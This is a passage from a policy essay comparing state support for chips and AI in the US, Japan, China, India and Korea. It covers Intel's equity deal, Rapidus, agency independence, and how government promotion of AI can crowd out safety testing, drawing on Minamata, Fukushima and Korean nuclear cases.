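Commerce has been firmer with companies that had no final contract. In June 2026, twelve companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting for final contracts, and two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received awards by mid-July. The largest proposed grant among the rest was $750 million for Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide chips and went through bankruptcy in 2025. Making a weak company wait doesn't rule out a grant, but it keeps public money out of a plant that the government might later feel bound to rescue.

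By far the largest award that Commerce has cancelled went to Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a $7.4 billion national research centre. In August 2025 the department declared that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month, and Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, losing about $64 million. The cancellation had nothing to do with performance. The loss was small because Natcast was still hiring people and planning buildings, the stage at which the example above suggests a government can most easily stop.

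### Intel's award

The contract with Intel, the largest American maker of processors, came closer to the Korean rule. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, describes an award of up to $7.8 billion for plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, plus $65 million for training. To collect the money, Intel had to meet targets for spending, construction, new manufacturing processes and output, and win outside customers for its foundry business. The customer requirement was the most useful condition because it depended on other companies' decisions, and officials could not easily fake it.

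Intel was far from meeting it. The company lost nearly $19 billion in 2024. In February 2025 it postponed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, and in July it said it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. By then it had received $2.2 billion of the award.

In August 2025 the government released the remaining $5.7 billion of Intel's grant in return for shares, although strict discipline would have meant withholding it until the customers arrived. Intel announced that the government would acquire 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. The payment also included $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the American military. The government gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to share in the projects' profits. It also accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the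 directors on most matters.

Commerce also deleted every milestone that Intel had not reached. It declared all six Intel projects complete, on the grounds that Intel had already spent enough on them, and no longer requires reports on the old milestones. The Ohio plant therefore counts as complete about five years before Intel expects to open it.

The government was nevertheless willing to threaten Intel. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers from an Intel shareholder's lawsuit against the board and the Commerce Department. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to treat the offer as a negotiation. According to a summary for the directors, the lawyer said that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Trump had called for the chief executive's resignation earlier that month. Intel's lawyers reply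 that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

If the notes are accurate, Intel took the threat seriously, but the government used it to obtain shares and dropped its demand that Intel find customers. The main remaining condition is that if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry within five years, the government may buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share. At the share price of early November 2026, about $55, that right would be worth nearly $8 billion, roughly as much as the original award. This condition discourages Intel from selling its plants but does not penalise it for running them badly.

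The deal has done well as an investment. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is more than twice the $11.1 billion the government has put in. Taiwan's public also gained from owning shares in the companies its government supported. But Intel's share price is a poor measure of how its new plants are doing, because the company mainly sells its own processors. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that sales of its data-centre and AI products rose 78 per cent in a year. The foundry lost $1.9 billion in the same quarter, according to Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026). The falling cost of 18A, Intel's newest manufacturing process, is a better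 sign that the plants are improving.

Intel's foundry has been slow to attract outside customers. Intel wrote in its annual report for 2025 that nearly all the foundry's work was for Intel itself. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chief executive announced the first outside customer for the 18A process only in November 2026, without naming it. Two years earlier, Intel had told investors that it was finalising a deal with Amazon that included a chip on the same process, so a promised order is much weaker evidence than a paid one.

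The government has dropped its threat to withdraw money, but Intel warns in its annual report that it may itself abandon its next process, 14A, if it cannot find a major outside customer, and gradually move production to other companies, particularly TSMC. The government's shares in Intel may make such customers harder to win abroad. In a warning quoted by PYMNTS, Intel said that 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States, and that having the government as a large shareholder could bring it under foreign subsidy laws.

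### Japan's single bet

Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, the generation that TSMC, Samsung and Intel were then developing. Japanese firms had stopped developing new processes for advanced logic chips more than a decade earlier. Taiwan's first chip project chose to buy an older process that its engineers could master, but Rapidus started with the most advanced generation, using technology from IBM.

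The Japanese state pays for nearly all of Rapidus. In June 2026 the economy ministry added 150 billion yen through a public agency, bringing its total support to 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews' *Rapidus Pushes for Mass Production as Japan Adds to Its Investment* (2026). Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's share capital at 424.95 billion yen. The agency supplied about 250 billion of that, which leaves roughly 175 billion from private shareholders, or one yen for every fifteen from the state. Philips put up more than a quarter of TSMC's capital, so its judgement counted for much more than that of Rapidus's private shareholders.

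The ministry releases its money in yearly stages after reviewing the company's plans, so it has had several chances to stop funding it. Rapidus has passed some technical tests, starting its pilot line in April 2025 and making a working 2-nanometre transistor. But *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company had about 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to ordering in volume.

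Rapidus plans to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described reports that the company could not yet make working cells of SRAM, a type of memory found in nearly every processor. This could delay production. Earlier that month, a spokesperson had said that the schedule had not changed and that the research was confidential, according to *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check the share of chips that work, which is the best available measure of progress.

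Phoenix's *Japan Spends 100 Billion on a 2nm Gamble* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reuters reporting, cites an executive at a potential Rapidus customer that already buys from TSMC. He feared that TSMC would not take him back if he moved his orders to Rapidus and it failed. An analyst at the research firm Omdia thinks Rapidus could still serve companies whose orders are too small to get TSMC's attention. The article also quotes a government official who said that the success or failure of the Cool Japan Fund, a state-backed investment fund that has lost money, would be clear only after ten years and that nobody could take responsibility. It may be just as hard to judge Rapidus early or to hold anyone responsible for it.

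Rapidus has estimated that it needs about 5 trillion yen to reach mass production. The Japanese state has already committed roughly half of that, so its threat to stop funding is weak. Japan also has no second company to fund instead. Continued funding may still be right, since TSMC also made early losses. But TSMC had paying customers at the time, and the Taiwanese state had risked less than a hundredth of what Japan has already committed.

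### China's chip fund

China's main programme, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), buys shares in firms. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, mainly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies. The fund normally invests before a plant has proved successful, so it doesn't follow the Korean rule, but as a shareholder it can sell its shares or decline to invest again. Local governments also make their own investments.

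Many companies have failed. The best-known is Hongxin, founded in Wuhan in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan. Its founders had little experience of chipmaking, but they hired a former TSMC executive and obtained an advanced lithography machine, which the company then mortgaged. The money ran out, the local government took the company over in 2020, and its staff lost their jobs the next year without having made a commercial chip. The national fund had not invested in Hongxin, but a district government had, and it let the project fail after billions of yuan had been spent and with the buildings still unfinished.

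The fund backed companies linked to Tsinghua Unigroup, a Tsinghua University spin-off that bought chip businesses with borrowed money. Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020. A court-supervised restructuring passed it to new owners, and a court later gave its former chairman a suspended death sentence for corruption. As in Korea, production continued after the owner lost the business. The memory maker YMTC, which Unigroup had helped to found, kept operating and received more money from the fund.

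In 2022 investigators also detained the fund's general manager and several people from the company that managed its investments. These arrests were for corruption, so they are not evidence that the fund cut off firms whose technology disappointed. Two years later the government gave the fund's third phase more money than the first two combined.

The technical results are better than this history suggests. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and one of the fund's main investments. SMIC made it without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls prevent it from buying. YMTC became a serious producer of storage chips. SMIC's methods probably cost more than TSMC's, but outsiders cannot measure the difference well.

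China could tolerate failures because it had many companies and several levels of government willing to fund more. This reduces its dependence on any single supplier but is very expensive. Foreign sales are a limited test of the result, since more than four-fifths of SMIC's revenue comes from within China. American export controls have also pushed Chinese firms to buy at home, so SMIC's full order books partly reflect a lack of alternatives.

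### India's payments on extra sales

India's scheme for phone makers is the closest of the four to Korean export credit. From 2020 the government promised companies 4 to 6 per cent of their sales above the 2019-20 level for five years, if they met minimum targets for investment and sales growth. A company that sold $1 billion of phones in the base year and $3 billion later would receive 5 per cent of the extra $2 billion, or $100 million. If its sales did not grow, it would receive nothing, without any official having to make an unpopular decision.

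The government softened the rules once, after most companies missed their first-year targets during the pandemic. It extended the scheme by a year and let companies choose which five years to count, but it did not pay them for the sales they had missed. India later applied the same idea to 14 industries with a budget of more than $20 billion, and had paid out less than a tenth of that budget by late 2024. Slow paperwork explains some of the low spending, but companies in several industries also fell well short of their targets.

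Phones were the main success. India's phone exports grew about sixfold in five years, to roughly $24 billion in 2024-25, largely because Apple's suppliers moved assembly there. Apple's foreign customers are as demanding as the American shoppers who bought Korean shirts. But the scheme pays companies on the whole price of a phone, including imported parts. If a fifth of the value comes from work done in India, a subsidy of 5 per cent of sales equals 25 per cent of the value added there. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, has questioned whether such assembly justifies the cost. Paying on value added in India would reward companies for making more of the parts there, though value added is harder to check than sales.

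For chip plants, India's national government instead pays up to half the cost of an approved plant while the company is building it, under a programme worth about $10 billion announced in 2021. Phone assembly factories are cheap enough for a company to finance itself until the subsidy arrives, but few companies would spend billions of dollars on a first chip plant in the hope of a subsidy years later. A government could still hold back part of its money until the plant has sold chips to outside customers, as the US Commerce Department planned to do with Intel.

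### Paying for secure supply

Defenders of these programmes answer that they should be judged on security of supply, not sales. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, and a blockade or war could cut them off. The CHIPS Act directed the Commerce Department to prioritise a secure supply of chips for national security, infrastructure and the wider economy. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022. On this view, a domestic plant may be worth having as insurance even if its chips cost more than TSMC's and no foreign customer buys them.

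Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a crisis that would cost a country $500 billion, and domestic plants would prevent a fifth of the loss. The plants are then worth $2 billion a year as insurance, a benefit that would not appear in export figures. But nobody knows the probability. If it is 0.2 per cent, the same plants are worth $200 million a year, and officials who want to keep funding a project can always choose the higher estimate.

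A government that funds a chip plant for security still has to measure results, because a plant that cannot make usable chips in peacetime will not make them in a war. Officials can check how many chips a plant makes, what share of them work, whether defence and infrastructure customers have approved them, and how long production could continue without imported parts. Intel's agreement keeps one such condition, that the company deliver the chips it owes under Secure Enclave. But Commerce ended reports on the other milestones, and so gave up information it would need to judge security as well as sales.

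The projects chosen only partly fit the security case. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 59 per cent of the money Commerce had awarded by January 2025 went to plants for the most advanced processors, and only about 10 per cent to older chips. Cars, power equipment and many weapons rely on older chips, and TSMC and other large makers plan to produce fewer of them. Older chips are also easier to make, so a country that lacks advanced plants could get more security for its money by starting with them.

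Security arguments also make the soft budget constraint worse, because a company vital to national defence knows the government cannot let it close. The best protection is a second supplier. The United States already pays TSMC and Samsung as well as Intel to build advanced plants, and TSMC reportedly brought forward production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted more AI chips. Intel's defenders reply that it is the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors in the United States. If war cut off Taiwan, TSMC's American plants would lose contact with most of the engineers who design their next process. That is a good reason to keep Intel's research going, but the government can do so without treating Intel's unfinished Ohio plant as complete.

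## Are the agencies in charge independent of firms and politicians?

The American officials who released Intel from its milestones worked for a president who had taken a personal interest in the company. Few officials will stop a payment if they could lose their jobs over it, so a government's power to withdraw support depends partly on how it hires and protects its officials. Admirers of South Korea's method usually point to the Economic Planning Board, the pilot agency that Park Chung-hee's government created in July 1961.

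### How Korea shielded its planners

Korea's Economic Planning Board opened with 228 staff, who wrote the five-year plans, drew up the national budget and approved foreign loans. Han (2014), in *Operation of the Economic Planning Board*, a study for the Korean government, suggests that the board's control of the budget helped it win the cooperation of other ministries. In December 1963 its minister also became deputy prime minister. The board had representatives inside the other ministries, and Cherif and colleagues describe how those in the science ministry reported on whether the ministry was following the board's policies.

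Before 1963, passing the higher civil service examination only qualified a candidate for a post. The government then turned it into a competition for the posts themselves, and some of the best performers chose the board. Officials were promoted by seniority, so companies and politicians could do little for their careers.

The board authorised foreign loans, which were so much cheaper than borrowing in Korea that few licences can have been worth as much to a firm as a loan approval. This makes it hard to accept Han's argument that the board was less exposed to corruption than other agencies because it issued no licences and its budget work concerned only other officials.

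According to Cherif and colleagues, the board did not have to ask the National Assembly for its budget. But the Assembly still had some influence over it. A 1962 law required the government to submit to the Assembly its annual plan for guaranteeing foreign loans, and the heads of Assembly committees often attended Park's monthly meetings on the economy. Park's party held a majority in the Assembly, so he seldom had to fear a refusal.

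President Park's support mattered more to South Korea's Economic Planning Board than its formal powers. When ministers disagreed at the monthly meeting, Park listened and settled the matter on the spot. More than fifteen of his economic ministers had worked at the board. Choi Gak-kyu, who once ran it, recalled that every ministry could also report to the president directly. He thought the budget and the deputy prime minister's title would not have been enough to coordinate the ministries without Park's backing.

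### When the president disagreed

Park withdrew some of that backing in the 1970s. He ran the Heavy and Chemical Industry drive through Oh Won-chul, by then a secretary in his office, and left the board to manage the rest of the economy. When the board disagreed with him over the car industry, it lost. Examinations and secure careers protected its officials from companies and other ministries, but not from the president. The drive's results, both the new industries and the badly distributed loans, are therefore poor evidence about the board.

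Officials at the commerce ministry, who ran the export drive, had even less protection. *Late Industrialization, Tradition, and Social Change in South Korea* describes a ministry that hired on merit but also favoured people from the south-east, Park's home region. Park had officials replaced when they missed export targets, sometimes within six months. In 1976 the minister made 300 officials take a test and used the results to decide promotions.

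These officials needed the exporters to succeed, and the two sides grew close. Companies recruited former officials and used school and regional ties to gain access to the ministry. Officials and firms sometimes colluded to falsify export records. Foreign orders are hard to fake, but they are a less reliable measure of performance when the official checking the figures will lose his job if they are low.

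By the usual definition, South Korea's bureaucracy under Park was not insulated. Exports still boomed, so pressure from the president may have helped them more than insulation would have. But this worked only as long as the president cared more about exports than about rewarding friends. Park pursued both at times. The father of Daewoo's founder had been his teacher, and Cherif and colleagues think this probably helped the group.

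### Officials and firms as hostages

The political scientist David Kang argues in *Crony Capitalism* (2002) that Korean officials under Park were not much more independent than those under his predecessor, Syngman Rhee, or under Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. He also denies that Korea had a pilot agency. In his account, bribes bought loans and contracts throughout the period of fast growth, and scholars overlooked this because they assumed that a corrupt state could not have produced such fast growth.

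Kang attributes the growth to a balance of power between the state and business. The state was strong, but business was concentrated in a few large groups that the state could not easily replace. Each side could badly hurt the other, which limited what either could take. Kang calls them "mutual hostages". When a few people deal with one another for years, they can also make long-term agreements more easily, even if they enrich themselves in the process.

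The Philippines lacked a balance of power between government and business. Before 1972, business interests made more demands than a weak government could resist. After Marcos declared martial law, nobody could stop him and his associates from taking what they wanted. Korea's balance weakened after 1987, when politicians had to compete for votes and needed more money to do it. In 1997 the steel company Hanbo went bankrupt, and investigators found that at least $2 billion had disappeared from its accounts. Its chairman, under arrest for bribery, indicated that he could implicate bankers and politicians.

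Kang's account explains Korea's corruption better than the claim that its officials were above it, but it does not refute the argument that the state disciplined firms by making support depend on exports. He cites excess capacity in Korean industry as evidence that firms did not have to perform in return for subsidies. This fits the heavy industries of the 1970s but is less relevant to export loans, which banks made against actual orders.

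Kang's denial that Korea had a pilot agency also fits badly with a paper he co-wrote four years earlier. *Institutions and growth in Korea and Taiwan* (Cheng, Haggard and Kang, 1998) found that both governments used insulated pilot agencies to coordinate policy, and that their leaders reformed the civil service for their own political purposes. Kang's book suggests how both accounts could be true, since Park kept some posts for rewarding supporters and filled others by examination. If that is right, a government can get useful work from a few well-run offices without first reforming the whole civil service.

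### What a good official was worth

The histories can't show how much the quality of officials mattered, because the policies and the people changed together. *Personnel Is Policy (Implementation)* (Barteska and Lee, 2025) studies a case in which the policy stayed the same while the managers changed. KOTRA, Korea's state trade promotion agency, opened offices abroad that reported on local demand, introduced buyers to Korean firms and organised stands at trade fairs. Each office's main aim was to raise Korean exports to its host country. Between 1965 and 2000, 398 managers ran the main offices in 87 countries, and the agency normally moved them after three years.

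Barteska and Lee could separate a manager's effect on Korean exports from the country's because 184 of the managers ran offices in more than one country. If exports to Kenya rise when a manager arrives and fall back when he leaves, and the same happens at his next post in Peru, the manager is a more likely cause than anything in Kenya or Peru. Barteska and Lee also controlled for worldwide changes in Korea's exports of each product.

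Opening an office in a country raised Korean exports there by 38 per cent after ten years, on average. A manager one standard deviation above average in ability (better than about five in six, if ability follows a bell curve) raised them by a further 37 per cent. If a country would buy $100 million of Korean goods without an office, an average manager would raise that to $138 million and the better manager to about $189 million. With a manager one standard deviation below average, the figure would be about $100 million, so the office would add almost nothing while costing as much to run.

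Exports did not rise before good managers arrived, which suggests that Korea was not just sending its best people to countries where exports were about to grow. Losing a good manager reduced exports by about as much as gaining one had raised them. When Barteska and Lee assigned managers to offices at random in the data, the differences disappeared. Good managers seem to have passed on news of demand more effectively. When a country began to import more of a product from elsewhere, Korean sales of that product rose faster if the office there had a good manager.

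KOTRA also screened its managers. It usually gave new managers a minor market first, and those whose exports lagged were much less likely to get another office. Barteska and Lee estimate that exports would have been 6.5 per cent lower without this screening. In *Industrial policy is back!*, a blog post about the research, Barteska concludes that good and bad officials probably exist everywhere. Korea may have had an advantage because it noticed the difference and acted on it.

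A country that copies a successful policy but staffs it badly may therefore get none of the benefit. But the estimate comes from a job with a single target, measured every year in customs records, and managers may have won some sales at the expense of other markets. Officials who run a chip or AI programme usually have several aims and handle a few very large projects. They have no minor market to practise on, and they may have changed jobs by the time anyone knows the result.

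### Who runs today's programmes

The agencies now in charge differ in how they recruit, who pays for them and who can overrule them.

| Agency | Recruitment and pay | Budget | Security of tenure | Political orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's Economic Planning Board, 1961–1994 | Examination, then civil service career | Board drafted the national budget | Strong for staff, none for the minister | President could bypass it |
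| Korea's science ministry | Examination and civil service pay, with outsiders at the top | Annual vote of parliament | Strong for staff, none for the minister | President can direct it |
| US chip office | Many specialists from outside government, on federal pay | Several years' money, voted in 2022 | Weak for recent recruits | Direct from the White House |
| Japan's economy ministry | Examination, then civil service career | Cabinet proposal and vote of parliament | Strong for staff, weak for ministers | Cabinet can direct it |
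| Britain's ARIA | Specialists on fixed terms, outside civil service pay scales | Multi-year grant from government | Law prevents abolition before 2032 | Only on national security |

Two of the officials most closely involved in Korea's AI contest came from companies that entered it. Bae Kyung-hoon headed LG AI Research until President Lee Jae-myung chose him as science minister in June 2025. Ha Jung-woo ran Naver Cloud's AI research centre until the president made him senior secretary for AI the same month.

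Nothing published shows that either man influenced the results. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud in the first round, which counts against the suspicion that Ha protected his former employer. In the second round, LG AI Research did much better with the ministry's experts than on the foreign index. That may well reflect real strengths, but the public can't check the result without the teams' total scores.

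Korean law makes senior officials sell shares connected with their work or put them in a blind trust. Since 2022 officials have also had to report any decision that concerns an organisation they worked for in the two years before taking office, and ask to step aside. A minister can step aside from a single decision more easily than from a contest that the whole ministry runs. In *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory*, Jun (2026) reports conflict-of-interest claims about another contestant, Upstage, which was preparing to go public.

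Korea has a good reason to appoint people with industry ties, because it has few experts in building large models and most of them work for the companies that compete for support. Peter Evans would have recognised this problem, since officials who know enough to judge firms often come from those firms. Korea could follow Taiwan, which used foreign advisers, and ask researchers with no Korean employer to evaluate the models.

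The contest was not independent of politics either. Ha left the president's office and lost a parliamentary by-election in June 2026 as the ruling party's candidate. By the end of August he was standing vice-chairman of the president's AI strategy council. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that he wanted a review of whether the contest still served its purpose. A month later, the government was considering whether to hold the contest's final evaluation, though Nam adds that Bae said the project would go on.

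The American chip office had a better-protected budget, because Congress had voted several years' money in advance, but its staff had less protection. The office had hired many of them from banks, law firms and the chip industry to negotiate with companies on equal terms. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed dozens of the staff, who were easy to remove because they were still on probation. That March an executive order put the office under a new body for attracting investment, with instructions to strike better deals than the previous administration had. The office's officials could hardly have held Intel to its old milestones against the president's wishes.

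Japan's economy ministry, the successor to the MITI that Chalmers Johnson studied, still recruits officials by examination for long careers, so they can outlast many ministers. Their independence from firms is less clear. Tetsuro Higashi, a former head of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, chaired the ministry's expert panel on chip strategy and then became chairman of Rapidus in 2022. He knows the industry well but cannot judge his own company neutrally. Officials usually change posts every two or three years, as KOTRA's managers did, but unlike them they often move to unrelated work, so their records are weak evidence of how well they handled Rapidus.

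Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research such as cheaper computing for AI, has stronger legal protection than the others. It hires programme directors for a few years and lets them choose projects. It is only a loose parallel, because it does not have to decide whether to rescue a failing national champion. Parliament also exempted it from freedom of information requests, which makes it harder for journalists to scrutinise, although the National Audit Office checks its accounts.

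### Insulation and accountability

Critics of insulated agencies argue that officials who spend public money on private companies should be accountable to the public, but voters cannot remove officials whose jobs are secure. Park Chung Hee's planners in South Korea never fully faced this problem. After 1972, voters could not remove the president either, and workers had no independent unions through which to complain. A similar agency in a democracy would need to give the public a reason to accept its decisions.

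Even Han, who admires South Korea's Economic Planning Board, thinks its powers suited only an early stage of development. By 1989 its headquarters had 637 staff, and its officials were interfering in work that other ministries had become able to do themselves. The government abolished the board in 1994 by merging it with the finance ministry. A president's choice had largely created the board, and Jung, in *How a Powerful Bureaucracy Fell*, regards its abolition, too, as a political choice that depended above all on the president's preference.

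Many Koreans blamed the 1997 financial crisis on the merged ministry, which had controlled both the budget and economic policy with few checks on its power. The government took away its control of the budget, a later government recombined budgeting and economic policy in 2008, and the present one separated them again in January 2026. Korea has evidently not settled how much power one economic agency should have.

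Cherif and colleagues think an industrial agency in a democracy can be both independent and accountable, and they offer central banks as the model. Like a central bank, the agency would control its own budget, staff and policies. It would still answer to the government for its results, and to other agencies and firms for how it worked with them.

The comparison with central banks is most convincing for failing firms. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and deal with inflation afterwards, which is a main reason for making central banks independent. Ministers are similarly tempted to rescue a chip plant, because voters see the jobs now and the cost later. Officials with secure posts could more easily refuse a rescue.

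Central banks are much easier to judge than industrial agencies. Many target inflation, and a separate statistics office publishes the rate every month, so the public can see for itself when a bank fails. Export figures provided a similar check on Korea's industrial policy. An agency that pursues national security or technological independence has no such number, and its officials can always say that the benefits are still to come. A central bank also sets interest rates for the whole economy, while an industrial agency gives money to particular companies, which have far more reason to lobby it. Most central banks also earn enough to cover their running costs, whereas an industrial agency spends taxpayers' money, which parliament will rightly want to control.

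The East Asian cases do not show that an agency can be independent of politicians in the way a central bank is. The planning board got its way over cars only when Park's successor agreed with it, and ITRI's budget was safe only while Chiang Ching-kuo supported it. Cherif and colleagues acknowledge that a lead agency in a centralised system gains its power by being close to the executive. But a central bank's independence matters most when the executive disagrees with the bank. For other systems, Cherif and colleagues recommend a political consensus around the agency, which would be hard to build for AI while governments are still changing their minds about what to fund.

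A narrower kind of independence might be easier to achieve. Elected politicians would choose the industry, the budget and the test, and a separate body whose staff had secure jobs would apply the test and publish the scores. Members of parliament could then argue about whether the test was good, but could not rescue a firm that had failed it. In Korea, such a body could have heard Motif's objection instead of the ministry that had eliminated the company.

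## What state promotion does to safety

A separate referee would stop ministers from bending the rules of a contest, but it could still measure only what the rules cover. AI companies have little reason to spend time on anything else when a government scores them on how capable their models are. The government also has reasons not to look closely for faults. It has promised voters a leading model and paid for the processors, and it may own part of the company, as the United States does with Intel. A safety test that delays the product or disqualifies the favourite makes the government's policy look bad.

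Ownership could also make a government more careful, because shareholders lose money when a product fails. But a share price reflects harm to customers much better than harm to other people. In an interview for *AI Risk Is Only Beginning* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's AI safety institute, warned that AI agents can hurt people who have never used AI. An agent that deletes files or spends money on one person's instructions may harm someone else.

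### Rewards for measured tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding one task can lead people to neglect another. For example, supporters of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates may produce more by taking less care of the machines.

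In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, so time spent on one leaves less for the others. The worker shifts time to whichever task pays more for an extra hour, until an extra hour pays the same on each. A task that pays nothing gets only the time the worker would have given it anyway. They conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it, and that a flat wage is sometimes best. An employer can also restrict the competing tasks, or give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people.

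Korea's export test avoided this problem for product quality, because foreign buyers checked a shirt's stitching as well as its price, but they had no reason to check whether the factory polluted the river.

In a hypothetical AI contest, each team has 100 days of computing time to divide between raising its benchmark score and removing dangerous faults. A team earns benchmark marks equal to 4 times the square root of the days it spends on the benchmark, so 100 days earn 40 marks and each extra day adds less than the last. The model starts with 16 faults, and every 10 days of safety testing removes half of the remaining faults. The table shows what a team would do to earn the most marks.

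| Contest rule | Days of safety testing | Faults left | Benchmark marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety earns nothing | 0 | 16 | 40.0 |
| A quarter of a mark for each fault removed | 4.4 | about 12 | 39.1 |
| Pass mark: no more than 4 faults | 20 | 4 | 35.8 |

If safety earns no marks, a team that still spends 20 days on it loses 4.2 marks, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst teams on the benchmarks in Korea's second round. With a small reward for safety, only the first four or five days of testing are worthwhile, because after that another day on benchmarks earns more. With a pass mark for safety, every team loses the same 4.2 marks, so the ranking stays the same.

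A pass mark has weaknesses too. No team will test for longer than 20 days, even if the remaining four faults are serious. If the teams know the test in advance, they can train their models to pass it in a few days and spend the rest of their time on benchmarks. The result depends on who writes the test and whether they want to find faults.

### Minamata and Fukushima

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, Chalmers Johnson's model of a pilot agency, faced this conflict in the 1950s. The chemical company Chisso had a factory in Minamata that discharged mercury into a bay where local people fished. Doctors reported a severe disease of the nervous system in 1956. In November 1959 an advisory group to the health ministry concluded that organic mercury in fish and shellfish was the cause, but the industry ministry disputed that the mercury came from the factory. Chisso was Japan's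 largest maker of acetaldehyde, a chemical used to make plastic softeners, and its output peaked in 1960. The company stopped using the mercury process in May 1968, when newer methods had made it obsolete, and the government officially named the cause that September.

People died because of the delay. In 1965 doctors found the same disease in Niigata, where another company was using the same process, and the authorities have since recognised about 700 victims there. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state had acted illegally by failing, from the beginning of 1960, to use its powers over factory waste. A study group at the National Institute for Minamata Disease, a state body, had already concluded that the industry ministry had resisted because it gave priority to growth.

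Japan's 1967 law on pollution said that environmental protection should be in harmony with economic development. Parliament deleted that clause in 1970, and the government created a separate Environment Agency the next year. But from 2001 the main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In 2012 an investigating commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's operator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power. In the 1990s another regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The Nuclear Safety Commission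 was outside the industry ministry, so having a regulator inside that ministry explains only part of the failure. Regulators also depended on the companies for expertise.

Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the economy ministry and restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first refusal under the new rules. But the government can still take powers away from the authority. In February 2023 its commissioners voted four to one to accept a plan that let the economy ministry decide how long reactors may run.

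Separating the regulator from the promoter does not guarantee safety either. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1975, and the Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. The Tsuruga decision suggests only that a separate regulator can refuse approval more easily.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

Korea's state-controlled nuclear operator bought parts from private suppliers, who had to provide quality certificates. In November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged certificates for more than 7,000 parts over about ten years, and two reactors shut down while engineers replaced the parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission found that a laboratory had helped falsify tests of control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people,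 including a former head of the operator.

The regulator did better than the industry. In 2011 the government had moved nuclear safety from the science ministry to a new commission, which ordered two more reactors to shut in May 2013 despite that summer's electricity shortage. Oversight was weak at the testing stage, because the laboratory worked for the supplier whose cables it was testing. AI companies that publish their own safety results, or choose who tests their models, have a similar conflict of interest.

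An export order made the problem worse by penalizing delay. In 2009 a Korean group led by the state power company won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The group would pay a penalty if Shin-Kori 3, a plant of the same design in Korea, was not running by September 2015. The plant's cables failed a new test in 2013. The Korean regulator insisted on cables that worked, and replacing the failed ones helped to delay the plant's opening until December 2016.

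### Do export markets bring safety with them?

Defenders of the East Asian method can answer that exporters have to meet foreign safety rules, which their own government cannot relax. Hyundai, for example, could not sell its Pony in the United States because the car did not meet American emission limits. To enter that market in 1986, it had to build the Excel to American crash and emission standards, 13 years before Korea began its own programme of crash ratings.

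Korean drivers received these benefits more slowly. In 1991, the worst year on record, more than 13,000 people died on Korea's roads, or about 31 for every 100,000 inhabitants. That was nearly twice the American rate, although Koreans owned far fewer cars. Bad roads and weak policing explain much of the difference, but until the 2010s Hyundai also sold many models in Korea with simpler airbags than American law required. Korean buyers suspected that their cars were also weaker than the American versions, so in 2015 Hyundai publicly crashed a Korean-made Sonata into an American-made one. The two cars protected their dummies about equally well.

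Foreign regulators can also punish an exporter. In 2020 the American road safety agency and Hyundai, along with its affiliate Kia, agreed on penalties of $210 million for recalling faulty engines too late. A Hyundai engineer had reported the delay to the American and Korean authorities, and Korea also ordered recalls. Exports helped enforce safety because Hyundai needed the American market and the regulator there had no stake in the company.

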